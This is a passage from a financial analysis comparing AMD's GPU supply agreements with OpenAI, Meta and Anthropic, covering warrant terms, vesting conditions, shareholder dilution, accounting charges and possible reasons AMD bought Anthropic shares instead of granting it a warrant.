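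Meta's warrant has the same main terms as OpenAI's. It covers up to 160 million shares at one cent each, has a top share-price target of $600, and vests fully only at 6 gigawatts, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Meta also made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt.

The filings differ in some details. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, while OpenAI's vests after delivery. Purchases by a third party on Meta's behalf count only if the chips are for Meta's sole benefit. AMD also measures Meta's order in gigawatt "equivalent", a term it doesn't define in the filing.

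Meta may buy faster than planned because its warrant expires on February 23, 2031. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that Meta would buy over five years beginning in the second half of 2026, so its purchases could run past the middle of 2031. To earn the last shares, Meta would have to finish at least four months ahead of that schedule.

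It is unclear how much of Anthropic's order is binding, but AMD's contracts with OpenAI and Meta suggest an answer. In each, AMD secured a binding order for 1 gigawatt and left the other 5 conditional. Anthropic's announcement also treats the first gigawatt separately and gives a start date only for that one. If AMD used its usual approach, Anthropic probably has to buy the first gigawatt and can decide on the second later. But AMD gave OpenAI and Meta each a valuable warrant in exchange for their commitments, and it may have had less to offer Anthropic.

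### What has shipped, and have any shares vested?

OpenAI and Meta each had their first Helios racks online by early November 2026, but no tranche appears to have vested, because AMD can't yet have shipped a gigawatt to either company. AMD expected its AI chips to bring in more revenue than its server CPUs for the first time in the fourth quarter, so the chips made up less than half of its $8.5 billion in third-quarter data-center revenue, or under $4.25 billion. At about $20 billion per gigawatt, that is around a fifth of a gigawatt, even if OpenAI had bought every chip. AMD forecast only about $17 billion in fourth-quarter revenue from all its products, which is less than the price of one gigawatt, so the first tranches are unlikely to vest before 2027.

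AMD's share price has moved much faster than its deliveries. It climbed above $600, and the company's market value passed $1 trillion, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. Meta still has to buy the chips before its shares are released. It is unclear from AMD's summaries of the warrants whether the price must exceed a target for only one day or must be above it when the customer reaches its purchase milestone. This could matter a great deal for the last tranche, because the shares had fallen back to about $515 on November 11.

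### The three deals side by side

The table compares the announced and filed terms. The conditions for the second half of the Anthropic investment come from press reports because AMD and Anthropic haven't published them.

| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 6, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | July 22, 2026 |
| Capacity | Up to 6 gigawatts, with 1 binding | Up to 6 gigawatts, with 1 binding | Up to 2 gigawatts, with no announced minimum |
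| Chip generations | MI450 Series, then later generations | Custom chip based on the MI450, then later generations | MI455X only |
| Planned start | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Direction of equity | OpenAI can earn AMD shares | Meta can earn AMD shares | AMD buys Anthropic shares |
| Trigger | Chip purchases, AMD's share price and OpenAI's technical and commercial milestones | Chip purchases, AMD's share price and Meta's technical and commercial milestones | Anthropic's IPO for the first half; reportedly deployment milestones for the rest |
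| Cost to AMD | Up to 160 million new shares | Up to 160 million new shares | Up to $5 billion in cash, of which it has paid $2.5 billion |
| What AMD holds afterwards | Up to $1.6 million in cash and no OpenAI shares | Up to $1.6 million in cash and no Meta shares | 30.1 million Anthropic shares so far |
| Time limit | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 | AMD expects to invest through its 2028 fiscal year |

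The OpenAI and Meta deployments use multiple generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs. For Anthropic's 2 gigawatts, AMD has named only the MI455X, so it would have to win any later order from Anthropic separately. AMD's website nevertheless groups the three customers together and describes all their deployments as using multiple generations.

### What each gigawatt costs AMD's owners

If OpenAI bought all 6 gigawatts and earned all 160 million AMD shares, AMD's owners would give up stock worth $82.4 billion at $515 a share, or about $13.7 billion per gigawatt. AMD is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside an order of up to 2 gigawatts, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

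AMD would give the customer the $13.7 billion in return for its orders, by issuing it new shares for almost no money. The $2.5 billion is the price of an asset, which AMD could later sell for more or less than it paid.

If AMD had offered Anthropic the same terms per gigawatt that it gave OpenAI, Anthropic could have earned about 53.3 million AMD shares by buying 2 gigawatts of chips. At $515 each, the shares would be worth $27.5 billion, and Anthropic would have paid $533,000 for them.

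The warrants AMD gave OpenAI and Meta dilute AMD's shareholders when exercised, whereas its purchase of Anthropic shares does not. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in the second quarter of 2026, and would have about 1.95 billion if both customers exercised their warrants in full. A 1 percent stake would then shrink to 0.84 percent. The two customers would together own about a sixth of AMD (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*).

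AMD appeals to Anthropic as a supplier partly because it has no product that competes with Claude, but these warrants could give two of Anthropic's competitors about 8 percent of AMD each. Stakes of that size wouldn't let them control the company, and they might sell the shares quickly. AMD would also still want to sell to everyone. But if racks were scarce, Anthropic might worry that AMD would fill its competitors' orders first.

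The $13.7 billion per gigawatt depends heavily on the date used for AMD's share price. At the $165 price before the OpenAI deal, the 160 million shares were worth $26.4 billion, or $4.4 billion per gigawatt. On November 24, 2026, *AMD (NASDAQ* (Scott, 2026) valued each full warrant at about $72.6 billion, which implies about $454 a share and $12.1 billion per gigawatt. The value had fallen by almost $10 billion in 13 days. At $600 a share, each warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt.

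Some of these warrant values are large relative to the price of the chips because AMD promised a number of shares, not a dollar amount, and the shares later became much more valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's purchases could be worth as much as $100 billion, and at $515 a share Meta's warrant would return $82.4 billion of that. AMD's market value rose from $267 billion before the OpenAI deal to about $840 billion at the same share price, so its owners gained far more than the warrants would take from them.

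Whether AMD made a good bargain depends on how much of that rise in its shares came from the two deals. OpenAI's order, and later Meta's, helped persuade investors that AMD could compete with Nvidia in large AI systems. But AMD's sales of ordinary server CPUs also grew quickly. Su said in November that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled in a year. OpenAI and Meta benefit from any rise in the shares, including the part that would have happened without them.

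When AMD announced each deal, Hu predicted that it would increase AMD's adjusted earnings per share. That seems plausible. If both warrants vested in full, AMD would have about 20 percent more shares, so it would need about 20 percent more profit to keep its earnings per share the same. Selling 12 gigawatts at about $20 billion per gigawatt would bring in about $240 billion, or roughly $48 billion a year over five years. AMD's total revenue in 2025 was $34.6 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Unless AMD made very little profit on the racks, the extra sales would more than make up for the extra shares. If the customers bought much less, they would also earn fewer shares.

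This protects AMD in a slump. Suppose OpenAI bought 1 gigawatt and then stopped, and the first tranche held a sixth of the shares. AMD would issue about 26.7 million shares, and the other 133 million would never vest. If AMD's stock had also fallen to $100, the issued shares would be worth $2.7 billion. The Anthropic investment has no such protection, because AMD has already paid half of it.

In a boom, by contrast, OpenAI and Meta would take a large part of the gain in AMD's value, while AMD would keep all the profit on its Anthropic shares. But even if Anthropic's shares tripled from the IPO price, AMD would gain $5 billion on its November purchase, much less than the value of either warrant.

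The warrants could also help pay for the chips. OpenAI will be able to sell the AMD shares it receives, subject to securities laws and some contractual limits. If it earned a first tranche of 26.7 million shares and sold them at $515, it would raise $13.7 billion, about two-thirds of the estimated price of its next gigawatt of racks. AMD's investment of up to $5 billion would cover at most 14 percent of the estimated price of Anthropic's order. The concern that AMD is financing its own sales therefore applies much more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

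Meta needed less help paying for chips, because it is very profitable and can borrow billions on its own credit. Meta still received the same warrant as OpenAI, so AMD was probably using the shares mainly to win and keep large orders. With OpenAI, AMD may also have wanted to help a customer short of cash.

### How the warrants appear in AMD's accounts

Under U.S. accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer for buying its products generally has to treat their value as a discount. Suppose OpenAI pays AMD $20 billion for racks and earns shares that were valued at $4 billion when AMD granted the warrant. AMD collects $20 billion in cash but reports $16 billion in revenue. The discount is generally based on the grant-date value, so it doesn't grow if AMD's stock later rises. If a warrant's terms require AMD to treat it as a liability, AMD also has to report later changes in its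 value as gains or losses, separately from sales.

AMD took a non-cash charge for the two warrants in the third quarter of 2026. Colliander puts it at $1.097 billion, or 66 cents a share. Citing Reuters, Colliander explains that AMD booked the charge because deliveries under the agreements were starting. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) also linked the timing to the first MI450 shipments.

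The charge seems too large to be only a discount on those first shipments. AMD's AI revenue that quarter corresponds to at most about a fifth of a gigawatt, and much of it presumably came from older chips and other customers. At the $4.4 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's warrant was worth before the deal, a discount on a fifth of a gigawatt would be about $0.9 billion. 东方财富网's summary of AMD's November call describes the warrants as causing large non-cash "fair value" adjustments, so part of the charge probably reflects the rise in AMD's share price since it granted them. The charge could also be larger because the first tranches contain more than a sixth of the shares.

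Investors can easily miss this cost because AMD's headline profit of $2.09 a share for the quarter excludes the warrants. That profit is a "non-GAAP" figure, meaning that AMD leaves out items it considers unhelpful for judging the business. The excluded 66 cents a share is nearly a third of the headline profit. The shares are part of what AMD gives up to make the sales, so an investor who ignored them would overestimate how profitable OpenAI's and Meta's orders are. AMD can still reasonably argue that a charge that swings with its own share price reveals little about how well it is selling chips.

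AMD records its Anthropic shares as an asset instead. It would have to treat part of the investment as a discount on sales only if it had overpaid for the shares, and it paid the IPO price. As a result, AMD could sell OpenAI and Anthropic a gigawatt of racks each at the same price and report more revenue from Anthropic.

### Why did AMD buy shares this time instead of giving them away?

On the day of the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* pointed out that the equity ran in the opposite direction from the OpenAI deal, but gave no reason. AMD and Anthropic don't appear to have explained it either. Two things need explaining: why Anthropic received no warrant, and why AMD invested in Anthropic.

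AMD was in a much stronger position by July 2026, which probably explains much of the first difference. When OpenAI signed, Helios was still in development, and AMD had no other customer for gigawatts of GPUs. OpenAI was taking a risk on a system that AMD would not ship in volume for almost a year, so it could reasonably ask for something in return. By the time Anthropic signed, AMD had agreements for up to 12 gigawatts, and Helios was in production. AMD reported a profit of $2.297 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up from $872 million a year earlier.

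The Meta deal complicates this explanation, because AMD already had OpenAI as a customer in February 2026 and still gave Meta a warrant of the same size, with the same top price target. Meta had helped to develop Helios and was committing to several generations of chips, which may have earned it the warrant. It has also long been one of the world's largest buyers of data-center equipment, so it could threaten to spend its money elsewhere.

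Scarce supply, like AMD's stronger position, may also help explain why Anthropic received no warrant. A company that can sell every rack it makes has little reason to offer a discount. AMD was short of supply by November, and Anthropic's own shortage of computing made it hard for Anthropic to insist on a warrant. This evidence is fairly good, although AMD's clearest statements about the shortage came after the companies had agreed on terms.

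The smaller size of Anthropic's order does not fully explain the difference, because AMD could have used the same formula to offer a smaller warrant of about 53 million shares. AMD also seems to have valued Anthropic highly as a customer. According to a SemiAnalysis report described by Tom's Hardware, a settings file that an AMD senior director had posted publicly gave Anthropic the maximum of 30 "priority boost" points, the same as very large customers such as Meta. SemiAnalysis reported this a few days before AMD confirmed that Anthropic was a customer.

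The length of the commitment may matter more than its size. The warrants reward OpenAI and Meta for continuing to buy AMD's chips into 2030 or 2031, including models AMD has not finished designing. Anthropic has ordered only the MI455X. AMD would gain little from a multi-year warrant for a customer that might install one generation and then stop buying. This explanation fits the published terms well, but neither company has given it.

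The best evidence for why AMD invested in Anthropic is that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all promised to invest before it did. Anthropic evidently prefers, or at least regularly accepts, suppliers that buy its shares, and AMD did the same. The points above don't explain the investment, since a seller with plenty of customers doesn't need to pay one of them.

AMD had little reason to make a similar investment in Meta, because Meta doesn't need another investor and anyone can buy its shares on the stock market. Anthropic's shares were much harder to get in July 2026, so the chance to buy some may have been partly a benefit to AMD.

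Anthropic's coming listing clearly affected the timing and price of AMD's first purchase, but it is less clear that the listing led AMD to invest. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic long before it filed for an IPO, and AMD did not mention a listing in its July commitment. A company preparing to go public might want to show investors that a major chipmaker was also buying its shares, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced the deal.

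The most likely reasons Anthropic got no warrant are AMD's stronger position and the shortage of chips. Anthropic's habit of selling shares to its suppliers best explains the investment. The explanation for the lack of a warrant could be wrong, because AMD may have given Anthropic a discount in another form. Cutting the price of each rack by a fifth, for example, would save Anthropic about $4 billion per gigawatt, close to what OpenAI's warrant was worth per gigawatt just before its deal. AMD and Anthropic haven't published the price, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic accepted worse terms than OpenAI or got a lower price instead of a warrant.
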